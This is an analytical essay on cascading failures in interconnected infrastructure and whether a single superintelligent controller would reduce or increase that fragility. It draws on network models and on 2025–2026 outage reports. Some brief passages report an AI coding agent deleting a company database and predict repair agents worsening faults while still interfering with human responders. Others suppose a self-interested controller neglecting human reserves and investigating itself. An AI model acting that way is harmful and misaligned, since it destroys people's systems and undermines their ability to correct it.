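*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) explains this delay with the branching model. At the threshold, r is 1, so the damage spreads slowly and may die out. But each loss makes the networks more fragile, which gradually pushes r above 1. In an epidemic, r falls instead, because there are fewer people left to infect.

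The delay grows with the cube root of the network's size, so a network with 1,000 times as many nodes takes about ten times as many rounds of failure to collapse. The chance of collapse depends on the cube of the number of initial failures, divided by the size of the network. The larger network therefore needs ten times as many initial failures for the same risk, but the share of its nodes that must fail is only a hundredth as large. A worldwide network near its threshold could collapse after losing a very small share of its nodes. The delay would give a controller time to act if it tracked individual failures instead of waiting for overall performance to drop.

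### Some links, but not too many

Links can also reduce cascades by letting a neighbour absorb part of a surge. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models this with grains of sand, representing load, that fall on random nodes. A node that collects as many grains as it has links topples and sends one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple too. A small share of the grains disappears on the way, so the sand does not build up forever.

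A simulation used two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network and a chance p of having one link to the other. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70 percent. At p = 0.075, there were about 150 links between the networks, compared with 3,000 inside each. With more links between the networks, large cascades became more common again.

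The branching model helps explain the improvement. In an isolated network of this kind, r is 1, because a node with more links is less likely to topple but sheds more grains when it does. With p at 0.075, the average number of further topplings inside the same network falls to about 0.98. The rest happen in the neighbouring network, where most cascades are small and soon stop. With too many links between the networks, load returns to the first network, and cascades that start in the neighbouring one spread to it more easily.

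As Brummitt and colleagues added links between the two networks, the largest cascades across both grew. New links let the nodes hold more sand, so more could fall. When they redirected existing links to the other network instead, these cascades did not grow significantly. The growth therefore came mainly from the extra load rather than from the connection itself. In real power grids, new connections often bring extra load, because companies build new lines to carry more power.

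There is also no single best level of linking between networks. The smallest cascades were rarest when the networks were not linked to each other. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the weaker network did best with p at about 0.05 and the stronger at about 0.3. Separate owners would disagree about which level to use. A single controller could choose one for both networks, but it would still have to decide whether to protect each region or the whole.

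Brummitt and colleagues also tested the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, joined by eight links. Adding eight more reduced the largest cascades in one of the grids. They acknowledge that sand does not obey the laws of electricity, so their figure of 0.075 is not a recommendation for engineers.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, see a similar trade-off in the world as a whole. Trade can make up for a local food shortage, but it also lets a large disruption spread. They borrow the example of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

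### Adding a controller

In these four models, parts fail and pass on damage according to fixed rules, and no intelligent controller intervenes. The models therefore cannot show whether a superintelligent system could stop a cascade, but they do show what would make stopping one harder. Integration is dangerous when each failure causes nearly one more on average, when strong links reinforce each other, when networks depend on each other without backups, and when new links bring new load, but having a single decision-maker is not one of these conditions.

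A large number of links may not be enough to cause a collapse. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) applies cascade models to American power projects that are waiting to join the grid. These projects share the cost of upgrading it, so when one withdraws, the others have to pay more, and some may withdraw too. The paper's proposed condition for a runaway collapse is that the projects depend heavily on one another for these costs and that sharing fails to dilute the cost to each.

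Some recent models include simple controllers. Pratap and Hans (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks*, designed one that moves load from failed nodes to their surviving neighbours. It first minimizes unserved load, then keeps the fullest surviving node as far below its limit as possible. In simulations that began with two failures, it prevented all further failures in every case tested, while simpler load-sharing rules did not. In networks with hubs, it sometimes did so by serving less of the load.

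Pratap and Hans also worked out how much load must go unserved. Suppose two nodes fail at once, each carrying 10 units. Each has a separate neighbour with room for 3 units, and they share another neighbour with room for 6. There is room for only 12 of the 20 units, so at least 8 must go unserved, even with central coordination. Coordination still helps, because two separate controllers might each send 6 units to the shared neighbour, which would then fail as well.

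*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the effects of possible actions several steps ahead and revises its plan as it observes the grid. In simulations, the planner changed the grid's connections early enough to stop cascades before more equipment shut down.

Central control becomes harder as a system grows, because the number of possible states doubles with every component that can be either on or off (Al-Rousan, Wang and Lin, 2025, *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System*). Ten such components have 1,024 possible states, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Al-Rousan and colleagues therefore gave each part of a power grid its own controller, which used information from neighbouring parts, and found this effective on simulated grids with up to 300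 nodes. A superintelligent controller would not need to examine every state and might find shortcuts that these engineers did not, but it would still have to wait for information from distant places. In a model of networked agents, *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) derives a minimum risk of cascades that communication delays impose on any network design.

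Some failures leave even a local controller too little time to act. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) analyses relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when the voltage gets too high. If the voltage jumps past a relay's limit, the controller must bring it back down before the relay's built-in delay ends. In some cases no corrective action, however large, can do this. The only remedies are then those applied before the jump, such as giving the relay a longer delay, changing a transformer's setting, or avoiding the switching operation that would cause the jump.

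## What recent failures of automated infrastructure show

Automatic controllers already run much of the world's cloud computing and electricity supply. They are far simpler than a superintelligent system would be, but they sometimes fail on a large scale. The official accounts of these failures include details that most models of cascading failures leave out, such as how operators responded and restored service. Three of the largest failures of 2025 hit Amazon's cloud service, Google's cloud service, and the power grid of Spain and Portugal.

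### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

AWS's data centres in northern Virginia had a series of failures from late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, until the following afternoon. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Because machines constantly join and leave the service, AWS uses software to keep DynamoDB's entry up to date. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and another, the Enactor, applies them. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that losing one would not stop the updates.

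AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two of these copies came into conflict:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, which was true at the time. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
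4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty. It also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

New connections to DynamoDB failed immediately, but other effects took longer. A separate program manages AWS's physical servers and has to check in with each one every few minutes to keep what AWS calls a lease on it. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases expired over the next two and a half hours. Customers' running virtual machines carried on normally, but AWS could not start new ones.

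Engineers found the directory fault after 50 minutes and fixed it by 2:25 a.m. The server manager then tried to renew all the expired leases, but there were so many that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. As a hypothetical example, if a manager handled 100 requests a minute, each request expired after five minutes, and the queue stayed above 500, every request would expire before the manager reached it. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the managers selectively, which cleared the queues. The leases were restored by 5:28.

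AWS could now start new machines, but another backlog delayed the network settings they needed. An automatic health check tested some of them too early and removed them from service, then put them back when they passed the next test. The switching overloaded the health-check system, and its delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the failover off, which brought the healthy machines back. The last services recovered in the afternoon, apart from some data-analysis clusters that took until the next day.

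Most of the damage stayed in Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though the copies were out of date. However, the data-analysis service Redshift rejected some users in every region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made it rely on a log-in system in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but then locked customers out, because its designers had prepared for an account database that didn't respond, but not for one returning incorrect data.

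### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's outage spread much faster. Every request to Google Cloud goes through Service Control, a program that checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. Each region runs its own copy, with its own database. Ventrata's online checkout depended on Google, and its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full.

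On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check and released it one region at a time, which is a standard precaution. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. The release therefore never tested the code, which would crash if it read a blank field.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google's system copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The regions had separate programs and databases, but all had received the same flawed code over the previous two weeks and then the same bad data almost simultaneously.

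Google had built an off switch for the new check. Its engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had the switch ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere after 40.

Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed. Programmers usually prevent this by making each copy wait a random time before trying again, but Service Control had no such delay. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the load to other databases, and the worst-affected region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records a disruption of two hours and 56 minutes to its software platform, which is a Google customer.

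Google took about an hour to publish its first notice because the page where it reports outages was down too. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost their way of finding out what was wrong.

Google promised to copy such data gradually, leaving time to spot errors, and to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that if a check breaks, requests go through anyway. Failing open makes sense for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for an hour does little harm, but it would be dangerous for a check that keeps two trains off the same track. An integrated controller would have many checks of both kinds, and someone would need to decide beforehand what should happen when each one breaks.

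### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from two unaffected countries, Austria and Hungary. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause, but most of the factors it identified concerned voltage.

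Generators disconnect to avoid damage if the voltage gets too high. To keep it in range, operators manage reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing any work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. A grid therefore needs equipment that absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises.

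Spain had too few ways to control voltage quickly. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. If such a plant halves its output, it absorbs half as much reactive power, and the voltage rises. Conventional power stations had to help control the voltage, but the rules did not specify how they should respond to fast changes, and a station that fell short faced no financial penalty. Operators had to connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. Spain also allowed its high-voltage lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left a smaller margin before generators began to disconnect.

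That morning, power had been swinging back and forth across the grid. The swings lowered the voltage, so operators disconnected some of the shunt reactors. Spanish and French operators then followed an agreed procedure that calmed the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

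The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when a transformer at a generating site in Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage. This caused other generators to disconnect, and they stopped absorbing reactive power too. Badajoz lost 727 megawatts 19 seconds later, and in the following second five provinces together lost another 928 megawatts. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Small solar units, including some on houses, also shut off, which left some transmission lines even more lightly loaded and raised the voltage again.

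With so much generation gone, the grid's frequency fell. Automatic defence plans in both countries disconnected customers to rebalance supply and demand. This is the usual remedy for falling frequency, but it could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers may have raised the voltage further, because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power.

By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. This kept the failure from spreading further. A small area of France near the border had a brief disruption, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

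The same lines then helped with the recovery. Most power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. A live line from a neighbouring country supplies this power. It also provides a steady frequency and voltage, so operators can add one section of the dead grid at a time. France was especially useful because it belongs to the continental European grid, which is so large that connecting a small part of Spain hardly disturbs it. Operators restored a line from France about eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco after about half an hour. Meanwhile, some Spanish hydroelectric plants started without outside power, which is called a black start.

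Portugal's only neighbour, Spain, was also without power, so Portuguese operators had to begin with two of their own power stations. Their first attempts failed, and a line from Spain helped them from the early evening. Restoration took a total of 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Portugal had less than a quarter of Spain's demand to reconnect, so the comparison does not show that restarting alone is quicker.

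This blackout supports the case for a capable controller more than the two cloud failures do. A fast automatic system controlling the reactors and power stations might have kept the voltage in range, and the panel says its recommended solutions are already technically feasible. In PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), the president of ENTSO-E says the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. The Spanish grid operator denied any wrongdoing.

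A single controller would also have had better information. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), the panel was still missing data from Spanish companies when it wrote its first report.

### A London data centre, October 2026

Operators can avoid some of these problems by keeping a second controller ready to take over. Google had one at a data centre in the London area, but it did not help when the power failed on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

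The building had two electricity feeds, A and B, as well as diesel generators and about five minutes of battery power. A routine test on 14 October found problems, so staff opened the circuit breaker on feed B to make repairs. Six days later, a fault in an underground cable cut feed A.

The generators failed to start because the sensor for feed B was on the utility's side of the open breaker. It detected voltage there, although no power could pass the breaker into the building. The controller therefore treated feed B as a working supply and never signaled the generators to start. The standby controller ran the same program and used the same sensors, so it failed in the same way. The control-room light at Three Mile Island had likewise indicated something other than what the operators needed to know.

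Staff tried to switch remotely to another supply, but the controller blocked the switch because it still registered feed B as live. The batteries ran out after about seven minutes. Staff then moved the building to a standby utility supply, and power began to return about an hour after the cable fault.

The building served one of three zones that Google had designed to fail separately. When it went down, customers' programs moved automatically to the other two zones and overloaded them. Some software that managed the whole region also kept sending requests to the failed zone and waiting for replies. AlloyDB, a database service, was supposed to move to another zone automatically, but in some cases it took up to 95 minutes to start.

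Service remained down for a time after the power returned. Many storage devices had stopped abruptly, and engineers held back customers' traffic until they had checked the devices, to avoid losing data. Most services were back a little over six hours after the outage began.

### AI agents and the outages of November 2026

None of the published accounts of these four failures mentions an AI agent. A cluster of American outages in November 2026 raised more suspicion that AI was involved, but it seems to have played only an indirect part.

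On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed for almost 24 hours. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries. The cause was a hidden defect that made some servers stop responding when they were busy. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams chat traffic had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have coped with all three together.

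As servers failed, the system automatically sent their traffic to others. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. If the rest had taken all the traffic, each would have carried more than five times its usual load.

The following day, a telecommunications failure disrupted 17 of the country's 22 main air traffic control centres. In the days after that, several banks and the National Security Agency also had outages. Officials had no evidence that any of these were connected.

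Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Senator Mark Warner's office linked the bank and NSA outages to badly applied security patches. AI tools had been finding software flaws so quickly that staff did not always have time to test the repairs. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with the patching. According to EconoTimes, the NSA cited planned maintenance and JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug. These explanations are less specific, but both could be consistent with a faulty patch.

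AI agents with authority to change systems have caused smaller failures. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The mistake was serious for that company, but it did not cascade through infrastructure.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts worse incidents once companies let AI agents repair routine faults. He expects the agents to usually succeed, but eventually to meet a fault they can't handle and make it worse by trying to fix it. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, possibly while the agents continue to interfere. The AWS outage had a similar pattern, with an automatic failover that kept removing capacity until engineers turned it off.

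Some companies limit the risk by having agents diagnose faults and leaving decisions to people. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at AWS that diagnosed a night-time fault in under 14 minutes and left an engineer to choose the response. About 97 percent of the agent's actions only read information. An integrated controller would not have this protection, because it would make the changes itself.

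### How well Perrow's theory fits

The four reconstructed failures match Perrow's definition of a system accident to different degrees.

| Failure | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Programs that each followed their instructions deleted a record in use | Overload, a familiar problem, caused much of the delay |
| Google Cloud | The crash reached every region within seconds | It took only one flaw and one bad record |
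| Spain and Portugal | Many factors reinforced one another within seconds | Solutions were already available |
| London data centre | A repair, a badly placed sensor and a cable fault combined | The backup system existed to handle exactly this kind of power cut |

Google's 2025 outage is the weakest example of interactive complexity. Google said standard precautions would have caught the flaw before it did any harm. The outage is closer to a component failure accident with a common cause, and it became global only because the regions were tightly coupled.

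The blackout is a better example, although Perrow's chart placed power grids near dams, among systems that are tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. Spain's grid had thousands of generators with different owners and settings, and a remedy for one problem helped to cause another, so the chart may no longer describe such a grid well. But Perrow didn't count an accident as normal if people could have prevented it by correcting known mistakes, and some Spanish generators had been breaking the rules on voltage. Whether the blackout counts as a normal accident depends on whether anyone could have foreseen how much those violations mattered.

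Microsoft's outage may fit Perrow's theory best, since it took a hidden defect and three ordinary conditions to cause it. Even so, the company could repair the defect once it found it. These cases support Perrow's view that such combinations will keep occurring, but none shows that its accident could not have been prevented.

The AWS and Spanish failures also differ in how tightly coupled the systems were. AWS's leases took up to two and a half hours to expire, so a faster repair would have had time to prevent most of the later trouble. In Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss and separation from the rest of Europe. A controller that thought much faster than people could have done a great deal in either case, provided it already had the right equipment connected.

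### Backups under a shared control layer

The safeguards that worked best did not depend on whatever had failed. Virtual machines in Virginia kept running because they did not need DynamoDB. France kept its power because the lines at the border disconnected without anyone in Spain having to diagnose the fault first. In London, staff could use a supply that did not depend on the faulty controller.

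The safeguards that failed often had separate equipment but shared instructions or data. AWS's three Enactors were in different locations, but they all changed the same directory entry. Google's regions had separate copies of Service Control, which all used the same policy data. London's two generator controllers were separate machines with the same program and sensors. In each case, one error could reach all the backups through the layer that coordinated them.

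An integrated controller would add a layer of this kind to every industry. Even if it released new software slowly, it could cause a worldwide failure by changing a price, a priority or a safety limit everywhere at once, as Google did with a quota policy. Staged releases would therefore have to cover data and orders as well as software. Some orders, such as an epidemic warning, would be hard to delay, so the controller would need to decide which were worth the risk of sending everywhere at once.

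As part of its repairs, AWS decided to limit how much capacity an automatic failover can remove at one time. This resembles Leveson's idea of enforcing a constraint, because it reduces the damage from a mistaken health check whatever caused the mistake. Similar limits could apply to how many ports or power stations a controller can shut down in an hour. They would protect against the controller's own errors only if separate equipment enforced them and the controller couldn't change them.

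### Restarting with no working system outside

In all four cases, the people making repairs could rely on something that was still working. Spain could draw electricity from France and Morocco, and the London data centre had another electricity supply. AWS and Google had engineers whose homes, phones and roads did not depend on the failed service. However, AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could finish restoring the service.

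If an integrated controller failed everywhere at once, it might have none of this help. Its computers would need electricity from power stations that themselves needed the controller. Some stations would therefore have to be able to start by themselves, using simple local controls that did not need instructions from the centre. ENTSO-E recommends testing black-start equipment, and the failed attempts in Portugal show why. The sites would also need a way to communicate with one another and enough stored energy to keep it running. Five-minute batteries like those in London would provide far too little, since Spain's restart took about 16 hours.

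The restart would also need a copy of the controller's software and settings from before the fault, stored where the fault could not reach it. Otherwise the restart might repeat the failure, as Google's servers did when they kept restarting and reading the same blank fields.

Everything would then have to restart slowly. Google and AWS both suffered a second failure when too many programs tried to resume work at once, and a grid can collapse again if operators reconnect too many customers before there is enough generation. The order of a worldwide restart would also matter, because fuel pumps might need electricity from a power station that could not run without more fuel.

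People would have to carry this out while the controller was down. After the London outage, Google had its staff practise the emergency procedure twice every shift. People who had lived for decades in a world run by a machine would have little experience of doing so unless they held similar exercises. Simple independent machines could do some of the work, but they would need permission to act without the controller and to ignore it if it came back faulty.

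Outsiders are also useful for investigating what happened after the system has restarted. Engineers from unaffected countries led the investigation of the Iberian blackout. In the United States, by contrast, the government dismissed the members of its review board for major cyber incidents in January 2025 and had not replaced them by the November 2026 outages. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the affected organisations were therefore largely investigating themselves. A controller that had caused a worldwide failure would also be investigating itself, and it might not be able to find a fault in its own reasoning.

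Even under one controller, a region that escaped a failure could help restart the others, as France helped Spain, if each region could disconnect and run by itself. The helping region would have to be free of the fault as well as physically separate, so at least one region should always be running older software and settings. But that region would also receive fixes for known security flaws late, and companies rushed out patches in 2026 because they feared leaving such flaws open.

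## Whether a single controller would keep slack or remove it

France could help restart the Spanish grid because it had power to spare, and the London data centre restarted using a standby supply. Reserves like these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A controller running the whole world would have to decide how much to keep in reserve, and that decision would largely determine how tightly coupled the world became.

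A reserve is worth keeping if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds the cost of keeping it. Suppose storing a tonne of grain for a year costs $50, and lacking it in a famine would do $100,000 of harm. The tonne is worth storing if the yearly chance of such a famine is above 1 in 2,000. A controller might still get rid of the grain because it cared less about the harm or underestimated the chance of famine. A grain merchant might get rid of it because most of the harm would fall on other people.

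### Why spare capacity tends to disappear

Improvements in technology could create slack, but people usually use it up. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this the law of stretched systems: "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", and people use any improvement to do more, faster. He cites, for example, a review of the 1991 Gulf War, in which designers had meant much of the new equipment to make the crews' work easier, but commanders used it to demand more of them.

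The same could happen to physical reserves. Suppose a port keeps three weeks of fuel because storms sometimes delay the tankers. Better weather forecasts might let it keep one week's fuel with no greater risk of running out in a storm. But the other two weeks' fuel would also have helped the port get through a strike, a fire or a software fault, even though nobody bought it for that purpose.

Woods based his law on observations of human workplaces, and he says it operates under pressure for performance and efficiency. The commanders in his example had an enemy to defeat. A controller with no rivals would not face that kind of pressure, but it might still remove slack if it served people who always wanted more goods, or if it had a goal with no upper limit, such as producing as much as possible.

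In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, a civilisation called Namqem gets slightly better automation and slightly smaller safety margins every decade, until it is too fragile to survive. Its people knew about the danger and thought they had allowed for it. The story illustrates the pressure to optimise, but it is little evidence of what a single controller would do, because it is fiction and Namqem has free enterprise rather than a central planner.

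Manheim makes a similar argument about the real world in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, civilisation will become so fragile that a shock large enough to destroy it is almost certain. He compares an old family farm, which needed a blacksmith and some draft animals, with a modern one that depends on satellites, computer chips and distant servers. If a farm needs every one of 100 separate services to keep working, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the farm has a 63 percent chance of being stopped at least once that year.

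The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that it fails if any of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
2. Economic growth does not create so much abundance that reserves become easy to afford.
3. Fragility is hard to find, so some failures come as a surprise.

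A single controller could make the first assumption false by choosing resilient technology wherever it mattered. It might also make the world so rich that nobody would notice the cost of large reserves. Manheim mentions the engineer Eric Drexler's scenario of this kind and contrasts it with one by the economist Robin Hanson, in which competition between simulated human minds uses up any surplus. A controller could prevent such competition. Manheim thinks effective global governance would plausibly reduce the risk, so his hypothesis is mainly a warning about a world without a controller.

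One of his arguments does apply to a capable controller. Moderate spending on resilience can make the eventual failure worse, because it makes small failures rarer and so people keep adding complexity for longer before a failure prompts them to stop. Carmakers, for example, had tried to reduce supply-chain risks, but after the 2011 Japanese tsunami they found that all their metallic paint suppliers bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. A controller with every supplier's records could have discovered this beforehand. But if it prevented nearly all small failures, it would have little experience of how the rest of the world copes with them, and its idle reserves would seem unnecessary.

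### What changes when one owner bears the loss

Firms have a reason to keep too little slack even when they understand the risk. Manheim observes that a firm can lose only what it has, although its failure may do much more damage to others. It therefore spends less on resilience than would be best for everyone.

*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) uses a model to show how large this effect can be. In the simplest version, plots of land lie in a single row, and lightning strikes one at random. If that plot has a tree, the tree burns and the fire spreads in both directions until it reaches an empty plot. With 10,000 plots and no planting costs, the paper's formulas imply that a single owner should leave about one plot in a hundred empty. The fire then burns about 1 percent of the possible trees, and about 98 percent survive.

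If each plot has a different owner, anyone who leaves a gap gives up a tree mainly to protect the neighbours. As a result, at most one gap remains, and the fire destroys at least half of the forest on average. This would happen even if the separate owners understood the danger as well as the single owner does.

Links between participants can cause the same problem. *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, by Blume, Easley and colleagues, models participants who gain a fixed benefit from every link they form. Some participants then fail at random, and each failure spreads along each link with probability p. Anyone who fails loses the benefits and incurs a penalty. The cascade threshold, at which each failure causes about one more, is about 1/p links per participant, or 100 links if p is 1 percent.

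Participants who act in their own interest form slightly too many links. Each extra link benefits only the two participants it joins, but it increases the risk for everyone connected to them. The extra links push the network past the threshold, and it loses most of its potential benefit, which Blume and colleagues measure by how well the worst-off participant does.

The best possible network also goes just past the threshold, though not as far. It can do so only if the participants form separate clusters, each with slightly more than 1/p members. A large outbreak in a cluster spreads through one connected group of members, which is small when the cluster has only just crossed the threshold. A member fails in the outbreak only if both it and the initial failure are in that group, so the risk rises very slowly at first. In a huge network of random links, the connected group is so large that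 it almost certainly contains an initial failure, so belonging to the group is enough for a member to fail. Such a network should therefore stay at or below the threshold.

A planner that wanted the best result would form fewer links than self-interested participants do, but it would still use up nearly all the safety margin. It would also need an accurate estimate of p, the chance that a failure spreads across a link. If it formed 100 links per participant because it thought p was 1 percent, but p was actually 1.2 percent, each failure would cause 1.2 others on average. Separate clusters would limit the damage from this mistake, but a random worldwide network would not.

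Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, find that a planner would leave more room. In their model, firms need several specialised inputs, and they have more than one possible supplier for each. Every supply relationship works with probability x, which a firm can raise by spending money on it. The suppliers need inputs from their own suppliers, and so on through many stages. Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If a share r of the suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is

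(1 − (1 − xr)²)².

Applying this formula repeatedly gives the share of firms still producing after many stages:

| Chance that each relationship works (x) | Firms able to produce after 10 stages | In an extremely long supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 42% | 0% |

In an extremely long chain, the threshold is 84.4 percent, and the share of firms that can produce drops from 79 percent just above it to zero just below it. With ten stages, the decline is less sudden but still steep. Extra suppliers are a form of slack here, and they lower the threshold to about 65 percent with three possible suppliers for each input, and to 52 percent with four.

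Elliott and colleagues show that a planner who wants the most output after costs never settles near the threshold. A little more spending there brings an enormous gain, so the planner either spends more or, if strong relationships are too expensive, spends almost nothing on them and gives up nearly all production of these goods. Separate firms, however, settle at the threshold under a range of conditions. When a firm's suppliers are already reliable, it has less reason to spend on its own relationships with them. Once firms are at the threshold, a slight general shock, such as tighter credit, can stop production throughout the network.

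In both models, a single planner does better than self-interested participants, but how close it should go to the threshold differs between them. In the supply network, crossing the threshold means losing almost everything at once, whereas in small separate clusters the damage builds up gradually, so the extra benefit is worth a little extra risk. Both models assume the planner knows exactly where the threshold is, which a real controller might not.

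*Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks* finds that banks may lend too much to one another because they ignore the effects on banks they don't deal with directly. It also finds that they may lend to too few borrowers. A controller that took over the banks might therefore need to add some connections and remove others.

The advantage of a single controller depends on what it values. A controller that valued human lives would count a famine as its own loss. One that valued only the output of its factories might keep years of spare parts but no spare food for people. If it cared only about its own survival, its greatest possible loss would be its own destruction, however many people also died, so it would have the same reason to underinvest as Manheim's firm.

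Freedom from competition also does not guarantee that anyone will keep a reserve. *Studies On Slack*, a Slate Star Codex essay, uses "slack" to mean the absence of competition and argues that evolution needs a balance between too much competition and too little. With too little, a few animals might develop eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread. Similarly, a controller without rivals could keep a reserve needed only once in a thousand years without being outcompeted, but no rival would replace it if it kept none.

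### Designs tuned to expected shocks

A controller that cared about everyone's losses could still put its reserves in the wrong places. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle studied this problem in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, using a model of a forest on a two-dimensional grid. A forester decides where to plant trees and where to leave firebreaks, knowing how likely a spark is at each place but not where the next one will land. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive the fire.

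The best design has many small patches of trees where sparks are common, and a few very large patches where they are rare. It works well against the expected sparks, but a spark that lands in an area the forester thought was safe can burn a large part of the forest. A later paper, *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes*, describes such systems as "robust, yet fragile".

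With better forecasts, a designer can protect fewer places. Carlson and Doyle note that a forester who knew exactly where the next spark would land could prevent the fire by leaving that spot empty, and would need no firebreaks elsewhere. A controller with excellent forecasts might likewise keep almost no slack and have very few accidents until a forecast was wrong. It might store a lot of grain because droughts are common, but rely on one factory for a vital type of transformer because that factory had never failed.

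Manheim points out that designers of reliable computer systems already often use only as many backups as they calculate they need to meet their reliability target. This protects the system against the faults they expected but leaves little protection against others. Ecosystems have more varied protection because several different species can often do the same job, whereas a technological backup is usually a near copy of the thing it replaces.

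Vorobeychik and colleagues used a two-dimensional forest to test whether separate owners would avoid this fragility. They divided a grid of 16,384 plots equally among different numbers of owners, from one to 16,384, and made lightning most likely in one corner. The single owner put most of the firebreaks near that corner and planted nearly everything else. With more owners, each protected their own land from fires that might start on a neighbour's, so the firebreaks were spread more evenly over the forest.

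The researchers then moved the lightning to random places. Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners lost much less of their value than the single owner's forest did. When the lightning struck where everyone expected it, forests with fewer than about 256 owners did nearly as well as the single owner's. With thousands of owners and no planting costs, however, nearly every plot had a tree and the forest's value fell almost to zero.

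Some of the most useful firebreaks in the model existed only because neighbours did not trust one another's precautions, which is evidence against a single controller. A controller would have no neighbours to protect itself from, but it could copy the result, for example by designing each region as if the others were careless. The single owner in the model also treated its estimate of the lightning pattern as certain. A controller that allowed for several possible patterns would spread its firebreaks more widely.

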